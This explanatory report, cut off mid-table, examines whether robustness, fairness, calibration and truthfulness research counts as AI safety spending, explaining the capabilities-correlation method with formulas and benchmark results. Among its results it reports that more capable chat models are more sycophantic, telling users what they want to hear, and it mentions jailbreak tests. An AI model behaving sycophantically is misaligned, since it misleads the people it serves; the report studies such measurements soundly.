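# Correlation with general capabilities as a test for counting trustworthy-AI research as safety spending

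## What the test asks, and why safety budgets raise the question

Funders use "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for work on making AI systems robust, interpretable, fair, private and reliable. Anyone adding up what a government or foundation spends on AI safety has to decide whether to count this work. The decision is difficult because some of these properties also improve when developers build more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this overlap by comparing dozens of models' general ability with their results on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Results on around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with general ability. The paper offered the correlation as a guide to choosing research problems. Using it to lower a figure in a spending total needs a separate justification.

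### A grant for blurred photographs

Suppose a public agency pays a university group to build an image classifier that makes fewer mistakes on blurred photographs, and files the grant under trustworthy AI. Three years later, the group's classifier does make fewer mistakes, but so do most others released in the meantime, because classifiers in general have become more accurate. Should an analyst count the grant as safety spending?

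Something close to this happened in the 2010s. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took test photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and damaged them in fifteen ways at five strengths each. For each kind of damage, they summed a classifier's error rates over the five strengths and expressed the total as a percentage of the total for AlexNet, an early neural network, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, mislabelled 23.9% of the undamaged photographs, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Although both networks had trained only on undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 averaged 76.7 over the fifteen kinds of damage. On the four kinds of blur, it scored 75 for defocus, 78 for motion, 80 for zoom and 89 for frosted glass.

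Hendrycks and Dietterich then computed a second score, which records how much a classifier loses when the photograph is damaged:

relative corruption error = Σ(E_s − E_clean) ÷ Σ(A_s − A_clean)

Here E_s is the classifier's error rate at strength s, E_clean is its error rate on undamaged photographs, and the A terms are AlexNet's. On this score ResNet-50 averaged 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. It made fewer mistakes on damaged photographs because it was more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains in robustness were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements".

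Accuracy on clean photographs did not fully explain the corruption scores, though. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on these photographs (25.6% error) but had better (lower) corruption scores on both measures, at 73.4 and 92.8. Adding artificially stylised pictures to ResNet-50's training lowered its average corruption score from 76.7 to 69.3, the kind of improvement a targeted grant could have funded.

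Later work found the same mixture on a larger scale. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. With both accuracies on a stretched scale, the points often fell close to a straight line. For small images with added fog, the line accounted for 99% of the variation among 790 models. The pattern did not hold for some other changes. Among models that classified tumour slides from familiar hospitals with 95% accuracy, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

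*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that frosted-glass blur lowers the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures to text, by 9.4%. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found that even mild glass blur lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points on average. They also found that size alone does not determine a model's robustness. Which of two models is more robust can depend on whether robustness is measured by final accuracy or by accuracy lost. On clean pictures, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered 90.2% of questions correctly, and the four-billion-parameter version answered 88.4%. Under the mild distortion that lowered each model's accuracy most, the larger one lost more (8.3 points, against 7.0) but still scored higher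 (81.9%, against 81.4%).

### What the properties are

General capability is what a model can do across many ordinary knowledge and reasoning tasks. A model that gets better at school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension together has gained general capability.

Robustness means continuing to work when inputs are unusual, corrupted or chosen by an adversary. A robust road-sign classifier still recognises a stop sign under snow or with a prankster's sticker on it. The term covers both accidents and attacks, and work on one may have little to do with work on the other.

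Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from Ren and colleagues, it rains on 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain.

Fairness, which much of the technical literature discusses as bias, concerns whether a system treats people differently for reasons that should not matter. A lending model is unfair if changing only the applicant's race changes the loan decision.

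These properties may correlate differently with general capability. Ren and colleagues found low correlations for the main bias benchmarks they tested, while the results for robustness and calibration depended on which benchmark or formula they used. A single verdict on trustworthy AI would hide differences that an analyst needs to know about. It is more useful to assess each research line, meaning a body of work on one property that a funder might count separately.

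### How the idea developed

The reasoning behind the test is older than any of these benchmarks. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot stop the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, since even one breach of a ban may be enough. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He called the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, differential technological development. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines and antiviral drugs ahead of biological weapons.

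Bostrom added that a development which advances offence and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it. By analogy, a funder might score a research project as neutral if it raises safety and capability equally. But Bostrom did not treat capability gains as harmful in every case. He thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help reduce other risks. A funder applying his principle would compare rates of progress, but the principle doesn't specify how much a capability gain should count against a project.

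In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied the principle to individual research papers. Their premise was that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, since a more capable model avoids some failures but can also do more damage in the wrong hands. In their example, a researcher improves a model's score on some safety measure. The researcher might raise that score alone or also raise the model's general capability, which makes the effect on overall safety harder to judge. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the unintended rise in capability a "capabilities externality"; a plainer name is capability spillover.

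Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes some stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. They argued that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. Their example was anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones are also better at this, but they showed that researchers can improve detection without much change in accuracy. Such a gain is called differential safety progress.

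They also drew up a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, and filled it in for some existing papers, including a well-known one on adversarial training, in which an attacker tries to fool the network while it learns. The method lowers accuracy on clean images and requires considerably more computation for training, so Hendrycks and Mazeika judged that it improves the balance between safety and capability. Adversarial training and the blur grant both count as robustness work, but they differ sharply on this measure.

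The origin of the word "safetywashing" is less certain. The earliest dated use found for this report is *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2022. Scholl modelled the word on "greenwashing". One reader replied that the term had been common in AI-ethics circles in 2018, mostly in Twitter conversations, so Scholl popularised it but may not have been the first to use it. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) gave a similar warning about AI companies that exaggerate their commitment to safety; Vaintrob noticed Scholl's post only after drafting it. In November 2023, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied the phrase to the meeting of governments and technology companies at Bletchley Park.

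In these earlier uses, "safetywashing" is mainly an accusation about public image. Ren and colleagues gave it a technical meaning. By their definition, people safetywash when they present a technique as safety research although it does no more for safety than for a model's other properties. They allowed that this can happen without intent, so a grant in a safety budget can fit the definition even if everyone involved was honest.

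### Three questions about one grant

People who argue about the blur grant tend to run together three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

The test checks whether, across many finished models, the more capable ones also get better scores on a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues did this with a rank correlation, which compares the models' order by capability with their order by safety score. The result describes the benchmark across a particular set of models and contains no information about any one grant.

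Finding out whether a method raises capability takes an experiment that compares one model with and without the method. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran one on a technique that evens out a picture's contrast before the network processes it. With the technique, their ResNet-50's error rate on clean photographs fell from 23.87% to 23.55%, and its average corruption score, where lower is better, fell from 76.7 to 74.5. The method therefore raised capability slightly and robustness somewhat more. Even when a benchmark correlates closely with capability, a particular method can improve the benchmark score while barely raising capability. An analyst who has only the correlation cannot tell whether a grant paid for such a method.

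Whether the safety gain would have come without the grant depends on what other people would have done, and when. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the team behind the 2024 study, argues for inferring the answer from the correlation. It reasons that capability will keep rising whatever safety researchers do, so they should work on problems likely to persist and leave those that shrink as capability rises to capabilities researchers. This is reasonable as a forecast, but a reader of the post pointed out that the more capable models may also be newer and may have had more safety work put into them. If so, safety research produced part of the correlation, and an analyst who excluded that research from the safety total would be penalising it for having worked. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link, but defended them as a practical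 starting point.

Timing also complicates the third question. If a grant produces a dependable classifier four years before the general rise in accuracy would have, a hospital that buys one in the first year benefits, even though the grant makes no difference by year five.

### Classification and priority

An analyst who had all three answers would still have to distinguish whether work is safety research from whether it is the best use of safety money. Hendrycks and Mazeika list three considerations for the second question: importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness (how few people already work on the problem) and tractability (how much progress more resources would bring). The blur grant may do badly on neglectedness, since every company that sells cameras or cars has reason to want the same thing. That is a good argument for spending future money elsewhere,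 but it does not show that the grant funded something other than safety.

The dispute over fairness shows that the correlation test can't decide whether a research topic counts as safety. *Beware safety washing* lists, as one form of safety-washing, talk of "safety" that really refers to AI being unbiased or not hateful. A commenter objected that if people want AI to be harmless in future, it seems fairly important to make it harmless now. Measuring correlation could not settle this disagreement. In the 2024 study, the main bias benchmarks pass the test because their scores correlate only weakly with general capabilities, but that result won't persuade someone who thinks fairness is a separate subject from safety. The test can rule out candidates for safety spending, but people have to choose the candidates on other grounds.

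The choice of what counts as safety research affects more than spending totals. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the limits of a discipline affect who counts as an expert and who takes part in public debate, and that these effects grow stronger once funding bodies build those limits into their own structure.

### Who needs an answer

Analysts need a rule for what counts as safety research before they can total public spending on it. In an estimate of what the US National Science Foundation spends on trustworthy AI, whether robustness or fairness research is counted can change what the estimate means. If the total includes work that industry would have done anyway, readers may conclude that safety is better funded than it is. If it leaves out work that made systems safer, they may conclude that nobody is trying to make them safer. The rule should also be clear enough that a second analyst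 could apply it to the same grants and get the same total.

Programme officers, who run funding schemes and write the eligibility rules, choose between proposals before the research exists, so they cannot measure a method's spillover into general capabilities. They can look at the track record of the line of research and require grant holders to report both of the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Written forms are a limited safeguard. When Dan Hendrycks recommended forms called X-Risk Sheets in the comments under Scholl's post, another reader predicted that people would fill them in as a formality, as psychology students do with safety questionnaires just before a deadline. A defender answered that a specific written claim at least gives critics something to contest.

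Applicants need to know which evidence will count, and they stand to gain from the answer. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, because researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work in safety terms. They also observe that early research on corrupted images proposed scores that control for ordinary accuracy, and that later researchers moved away from using them. If the rules let applicants choose the score, a programme officer should expect them to report ResNet-50's 76.7 and seldom the 105 it gets when the score controls for ordinary accuracy.

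## Computing a capabilities correlation, step by step

Ren and colleagues call their rank correlation a capabilities correlation. The calculation is short, and they published their code. Choosing the models and benchmarks requires most of the judgement.

### Building the table of scores

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues built two such tables, one for 27 base models and one for 26 chat models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training in following instructions. The models came from eight developers who let anyone download them, and ranged in size from a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a Falcon model with 180 billion. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen1.5.

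A co-author who posts as adamk explained in a comment under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that base and chat models are kept apart because different training techniques can make different safety properties correlate with capability. The method therefore makes most sense among models of one class, or even one family. In practice, the differences between base and chat models were smaller and less consistent than the team had expected.

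The columns came from twelve capability benchmarks. HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and COPA test common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. ARC Challenge has exam questions in school science, MedQA in medicine, and MMLU in a wide range of subjects. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and LogiQA and BBH test reasoning.

Researchers have some choice in which benchmarks they count as measures of capability. For example, Ren and colleagues treated GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark because its creators meant it for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made it half of their capability measure in *Safety, or Just Capability?*.

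Every model should also take each test under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues gave all their models the same 500 MMLU questions and used those results instead of the developers' published scores. Even the format of a prompt can change how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of the rankings with those from HELM, an older public collection of results. On four benchmarks with free-form answers, the rankings agreed poorly, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples. The comparison covered only three models, but the team still left those four benchmarks out of its main analysis.

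Filling such a table from scratch takes a lot of computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of processing on H200 chips. They released the results, so someone with a new safety benchmark can run it on some of the same models and take the other columns from the published data.

### Turning twelve scores into one

Scores on one benchmark may run from 30 to 90 and on another from 75 to 85. To stop benchmarks with more widely spread scores from dominating, the analyst standardises each benchmark's column by subtracting the column's mean from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. Each column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each entry is the number of standard deviations a model's score lies above or below the benchmark's average.

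The capabilities score is a weighted sum of these entries:

capabilities score of model i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

Here z_i1 is model i's standardised score on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and so on. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. The first principal component is the weighting that gives the models' scores the largest variance under this constraint. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ren and colleagues describe it as the direction that "explains most variation in model performance". Because standardising gives every benchmark equal variance, a benchmark gets a large weight when its results rise and fall with those of the others.

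Software may return the weights with all their signs reversed, since the variance is the same either way, so the analyst should check that the strongest models get the highest scores. In the main text of the study, the analysis appears to run directly on the standardised scores, but according to the appendix, the team's program first computed rank correlations between the benchmarks. A standard statistics package may therefore produce slightly different weights for the same table.

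Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B had the highest capabilities score, 4.85, and the smallest Qwen1.5 had the lowest, −7.56. If all twelve weights were equal, a model that beat the average by 1.4 standard deviations on every benchmark would score about 4.85. The scores are relative, so adding a model changes every model's score. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models, which are hard to run through the same tests. When they added OpenAI's GPT-4o, they had to drop BBH and LAMBADA and recompute all the scores. GPT-4o scored clearly higher than the open models.

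A single number captures most of the variation in the twelve benchmarks. The twelve standardised columns have a total variance of 12, and the first component accounted for 70.8% of this among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. If the benchmarks were unrelated, its share in a very large group of models would be one-twelfth, or about 8%. Chance would raise that share in a group of 26, but to nowhere near 70%.

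Newer benchmarks show a similar but weaker pattern. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed benchmarks created from 2023 onwards. The first component captured about half the variance, and all the weights were positive. Epoch AI cautions that a dominant component does not prove that one ability drives all the scores. Developers who worked separately on many unrelated skills, because customers wanted them all, would produce much the same pattern of scores. It is safest to treat "general capability" as a name for the correlation among the scores.

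### Would a plain average do?

shash42, a reader of the forum post, asked why the team had used a principal component instead of averaging each model's scores. adamk replied that an average is also a weighted combination, with equal weights. The principal component gives more weight to the benchmarks that better distinguish the models, which adamk considered more principled. But adamk suspected that averaging would give very similar results.

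The study's own figures support that guess. When an analyst gives b standardised benchmarks equal weight, the average accounts for this share of the total variance:

share = (1 + (b − 1) × r) ÷ b

where r is the mean correlation between pairs of benchmarks. For the chat models, Ren and colleagues report a mean of 67.5%. With twelve benchmarks, equal weights would therefore account for (1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12, or 70.2%, against 70.8% for the best possible weights. An analyst who wants a total that others can check in a spreadsheet gives up very little by averaging.

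Wang and colleagues used a plain average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. Its weakness, as the paper acknowledges, is that both tests measure knowledge and neither covers planning or tool use.

### Ranking the models by safety

The analyst then runs the same models on the safety benchmark and scores it so that a higher number means a safer model. Ren and colleagues replaced the percentage of attacks that succeed with the percentage that fail. For a test of knowledge useful in making weapons, they inverted accuracy, so a model that answered fewer questions correctly scored higher. Forgetting one of these reversals would turn a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8.

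Which direction counts as safe can be debatable. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refuses more often can therefore rank higher on one safety test and lower on another.

The last step is Spearman's rank correlation, usually written ρ. The analyst replaces each model's capabilities score and safety score with its rank, then measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree. If no models tie, the formula is:

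ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when knowing a model's place in one order is little help in guessing its place in the other. Tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the analyst then computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks, because the short formula no longer holds.

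This example uses six invented models and two invented safety benchmarks, A and B. Models are ranked from 1 (least capable or least safe) to 6 (most capable or safest).

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Safety rank on A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | |
| d² for A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
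| Safety rank on B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | |
| d² for B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 36 |

With six models, n(n² − 1) is 6 × 35, or 210. For benchmark A, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ 210 = 0.886, because the safety order is the capability order with two pairs of neighbours swapped. For benchmark B, ρ = 1 − (6 × 36) ÷ 210 = −0.029, so the two orders are almost unrelated. Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, which would make these 88.6% and −2.9%, although neither is a percentage of anything. Six models are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a real benchmark.

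### Training compute and image models

Ren and colleagues ran a parallel check that does not depend on the choice of capability benchmarks. They ranked the models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them, and correlated that order with the safety scores. Where no published figure existed, they estimated it:

training compute ≈ 6 × training tokens × parameters

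Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The team could obtain or estimate compute for 21 of the 26 chat models.

The two checks often agree because compute and capability are closely linked, with a rank correlation of 96.5% across base models. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations, the capabilities correlation was 78.7% and the compute correlation was 79.8%. But the compute figures cover fewer models, so a small gap between the two means little.

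The procedure is simpler for image classifiers because Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet as the only capability measure. They tested resistance to deliberate attacks on 63 models trained to withstand them. For calibration, the main text mentions 44 standard models, but the appendix lists 27. The calibration analysis also departed from the usual method for language models by comparing calibration with accuracy on the same questions instead of with the twelve-benchmark score.

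### What counts as high or low

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. They offer two comparisons for high correlations. Among chat models, the capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. In a 2015 report for a school district, students' scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college-entrance exams designed to measure similar things, correlated at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark with a correlation near these figures is not very distinct from a capability test.

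The cutoffs for low, moderate and high correlations are conventions. No theory justifies 40% as the line between low and moderate, and other disciplines draw that line elsewhere. The study describes the 41.6% correlation for RuLES Basic, a test of whether models follow simple rules, as moderate, but a slightly higher cutoff would have made it low. "High" has no exact starting point either, since many pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks have correlations between 50% and 60%.

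The 67.5% figure is also an imprecise comparison because it describes pairs of single benchmarks, whereas a capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a combination of twelve, in which the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. The twelve benchmarks' correlations with the chat models' capabilities score range from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA and average 83%. That average is inflated a little because each benchmark contributes to the score. Even so, eleven of the twelve are above 80%, so a safety benchmark at 67.5% probably tracks capability less closely than most ordinary capability tests.

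A correlation of −80% falls below 40%, but it means that more capable models reliably score worse, as Ren and colleagues found for weapons-related knowledge, not that safety and capability are unrelated. Desai and colleagues ignored the sign and compared only the strength of the correlations when they asked which group of benchmarks a test most resembled. A funder needs the sign, because the reason for spending on a problem that grows with capability is different from the reason for spending on one unrelated to capability.

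### A strong correlation on a flat benchmark

A rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose six models, from least to most capable, score 70.0, 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5 on one safety benchmark, and 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on another. Both benchmarks have a capabilities correlation of 100%. Now suppose researchers develop a method that adds three points to a model's safety score. On the first benchmark, that would move the least capable model above all the others. On the second, it would be less than a third of the gap between neighbouring models, and a company could get a bigger improvement by releasing a more capable model.

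Ren and colleagues wrote that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a high slope. Slope is how much the safety score rises as capability rises. They described MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text-adventure games, as having a low slope because scores changed little from model to model. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they reported slopes of 30.8 among base models and 38.2 among chat models, without giving the units. These cannot be percentage points per unit of the published capabilities score, because the chat models' capabilities scores span more than twelve units and accuracy would have to rise by over 400 percentage points across that range.

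Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that the term appears in a diagram of the method but not in the methods section, and questioned whether slope and correlation made a sensible pair. For a straight line fitted to the raw scores, one largely determines the other:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores ÷ standard deviation of capabilities scores)

This formula uses the Pearson correlation, which is computed on scores instead of ranks. If the correlation is already known, the slope adds only information about how widely the scores are spread. So nostalgebraist suggested reporting either the correlation with the variance of the safety scores, or the slope alone.

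In reply, adamk said the team had focused on correlation to have one standard measure across benchmarks and had not thought closely about whether slope would be better. Speaking personally, adamk agreed that variance was the more natural way to put the point. If models of very different capability get nearly the same scores, a targeted safety method will usually stand out, even when the correlation is high.

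But adamk added that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. On MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, most models in the 2024 study scored around 100%, so a new method has almost no room to show an improvement. To screen for this problem before computing their main correlations, Desai and colleagues measured the gap between the best and median models on each benchmark, rescaled it so that benchmarks were comparable, and dropped the four benchmarks where the rescaled gap was below 0.05.

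## Choosing the benchmark that stands for a research line

Funders sort grants by topic, such as robustness or fairness, but a capabilities correlation applies to a single benchmark. An analyst applying the test to a research line has to choose a benchmark to represent it, and that choice can decide the result. In the 2024 study, the capabilities correlation was 76.8% for one half of a fairness dataset and −37.3% for the other.

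### The 2024 results

The table shows selected results from Ren and colleagues. Most rows describe chat models. The ImageNet-A and PGD rows describe image classifiers, and for these the correlation is with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Research line | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | ANLI | Logic questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
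| | AdvGLUE | Language questions with altered wording | 65.5% |
| | GCG | Refusal under machine-generated attack prompts | −28.4% |
| | ImageNet-A (images) | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| | PGD (images) | Photographs with calculated pixel changes | −41.8% |
| Fairness | Winogender | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 75.6% |
| | BBQ, disambiguated | Questions that the passage answers | 76.8% |
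| | BBQ, ambiguous | Questions that the passage leaves open | −37.3% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| | TruthfulQA, written | Answers scored for truth and information | 72.9% |
| | TruthfulQA, written | Answers scored for truth alone | 32.8% |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
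| Oversight | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Robustness, fairness, truthfulness and ethics each have at least one benchmark whose correlation with general capabilities is above 70% and at least one below the study's 40% cutoff for a low correlation. Averaging the correlations within a research line would not help, because the average would depend on how many tests of each kind the study happened to include, and positive and negative results could cancel out.

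### Robustness

Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed collections of difficult examples are more open to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. ANLI, for instance, consists of questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and later models may answer them correctly. But this difference can't fully explain the low results for chat models. The three jailbreak tests, which check whether a specially built prompt gets a model to carry out a harmful request, also used attacks that researchers had prepared on other models.

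The study's results on unaltered questions suggest another explanation. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an older test of language understanding, and adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. The matching unaltered questions had a capabilities correlation of 61.7%, close to AdvGLUE's 65.5%. AdvGLUE++, which uses stronger alterations, had a lower correlation of 45.8%. When the team sent models harmful requests without any attack, the correlation was −18.2%. With the three kinds of attack, it was −28.4%, −31.4% and −42.8%. In every case, the correlation had the same sign with the attack as without it. The task itself therefore seems to matter a good deal. More capable models answer more questions correctly, with or without typos, but they are no more likely to refuse a harmful request.

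The correlations for the two image tests are 140 points apart, but the gap is hard to interpret because the tests used different models. For ImageNet-A, the team compared classifiers that vary widely in size, design and training data. More than fifty of the models in the PGD test are versions of four networks with different amounts of adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on clean photographs. The negative correlation may therefore mostly reflect how much accuracy each developer gave up for protection, and it is weak evidence of what happens as classifiers become more capable in general.

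None of these tests uses blurred photographs like those in the grant from the first section. An analyst who looked up "robustness" would have to choose between 97.9% and −41.8%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark would be a much better match, but the analyst would still have to decide whether to use the total error on damaged photographs or the error added by the damage, since the two scores led to different conclusions about ResNet-50.

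### Fairness

BBQ asks about short scenes involving people from different social groups. In the ambiguous half, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. In an example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. In the disambiguated half, the passage supplies the missing fact, so a model can do well by reading carefully. BBQ's creators meant this half as a comparison for the ambiguous half. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the disambiguated half as a safety result for its Gemma models.

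The ambiguous half's correlation also varies, from −37.3% among chat models to 30.8% among base models. Even within one benchmark, the correlation can depend on which groups are compared. Discrim-Eval presents decisions such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and measures whether the applicant's age, gender or race changes the outcome. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 33.2% among chat models when they used the largest gap between groups. For single comparisons, the figure ranged from 34.2% (non-binary and male applicants) to −43.2% (applicants under 60 and applicants aged 60).

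Many developers report BBQ as one accuracy figure. Desai and colleagues averaged the accuracy on its two halves and tested whether this figure belongs with bias benchmarks. They calculated the average strength of its correlations with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the sign, and subtracted the same average for other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like a bias test. In the gym question, for example, a model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it failed to recognize that the passage doesn't give the answer.

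The choice of benchmark affects how the public learns about bias in new models. Desai and colleagues checked eleven commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Developers reported BBQ accuracy for three of them (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6), and it was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a funder used BBQ accuracy to represent fairness research, that research would look much closer to capability research than it would on Discrim-Eval.

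The same comparison gave a different kind of result for DecodingTrust-Fair. It asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as education, age, race and gender, and marks the model down if its predictions differ between groups. Its rankings were more strongly related to those of knowledge tests than to those of other bias tests, by 0.14, but the relationship with knowledge was negative. Desai and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge of real inequalities may reproduce them in their predictions. A grant database could list both a project that narrowed the gap between groups and one that raised BBQ accuracy as fairness research, even though the first would work against the general trend and the second would move with it.

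### Truthfulness, ethics and oversight

TruthfulQA's correlation with general capabilities depends on how researchers score the answers. In the multiple-choice version, it was 81.2%. In the written version, models replied in one or two sentences and GPT-4o judged the replies. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model can earn a high truth score by avoiding the question. The truth score alone had a correlation of 32.8%. When Ren and colleagues multiplied it by the share of replies that were informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%.

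Three invented models show how this can reorder the results. A cautious model's replies are truthful 90% of the time but informative 50% of the time. A weak but talkative model is truthful 50% of the time and always informative. A capable model is truthful 85% of the time and informative 95% of the time. The cautious model ranks first on truth alone, but it ranks last on the combined score with 0.45, behind the capable model with 0.81 and the talkative one with 0.50. Someone funding work on honest refusals would want the truth score, while someone funding a useful reference tool would want the combined one.

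A benchmark's overall result can also hide large differences between its parts. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented content. Among chat models, its overall correlation with general capabilities was 56.7%, but the figure was 18.4% for question answering, 34.2% for summaries and about 89% for dialogue. Ren and colleagues concluded that hallucination benchmarks are generally prone to safetywashing, though this conclusion fits the dialogue part much better than the other two.

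In ethics, Ren and colleagues distinguish between knowing what is right and tending to do it. The ETHICS benchmark tests knowledge, and its correlation with general capabilities was 82.2%. Sycophancy is a tendency, and more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The distinction is plausible, but the team warns against relying on it without measuring each benchmark. Even within ETHICS, the correlation was only 38.8% for questions about duties, against 75.0% for questions about utilitarianism.

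Oversight research poses a different problem. GPQA and QuALITY are difficult tests, so more capable models score higher on them. Ren and colleagues infer that many oversight methods tested on them are really capability methods. But the supervision experiments GPQA was designed for would measure how well supervision works, which a model's own score can't show. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations don't separate the quality of supervision from the model's capability. If so, oversight research has no suitable benchmark yet, and the correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% describe the test questions rather than the oversight methods.

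The WMDP result also needs careful interpretation, because researchers can lower a model's accuracy either by removing hazardous knowledge or by training the model to refuse. When Desai and colleagues ran 1,000 WMDP questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model refused 666, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. On the inverted scale, where fewer correct answers count as safer, a model that has the knowledge but declines to answer scores similarly to one that lacks it. An analyst assessing a grant for deleting hazardous knowledge would need a test that distinguishes the two.

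### Calibration: one property, two formulas

Calibration is the clearest example of the problem because two common measures gave very different results on the same questions and models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Root-mean-square calibration error compares a model's confidence with how often it is right at that level of confidence. Lower is better for both, so Ren and colleagues reversed them before computing correlations. Among chat models on MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

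A short derivation explains the difference. Take a simple version of the Brier score that uses only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. Collect all the answers given with confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are correct. A correct answer has a squared error of (1 − c)² and a wrong one has a squared error of c², so the average is:

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

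The term (c − a)² is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Averaged over all levels of confidence, it is the calibration error term, and its square root is the root-mean-square calibration error. The other term, a(1 − a), is called refinement, and it doesn't contain the model's confidence. It is 0.25 when half the answers are correct and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. So:

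Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Here are three invented models, each of which gives the same confidence for every answer.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
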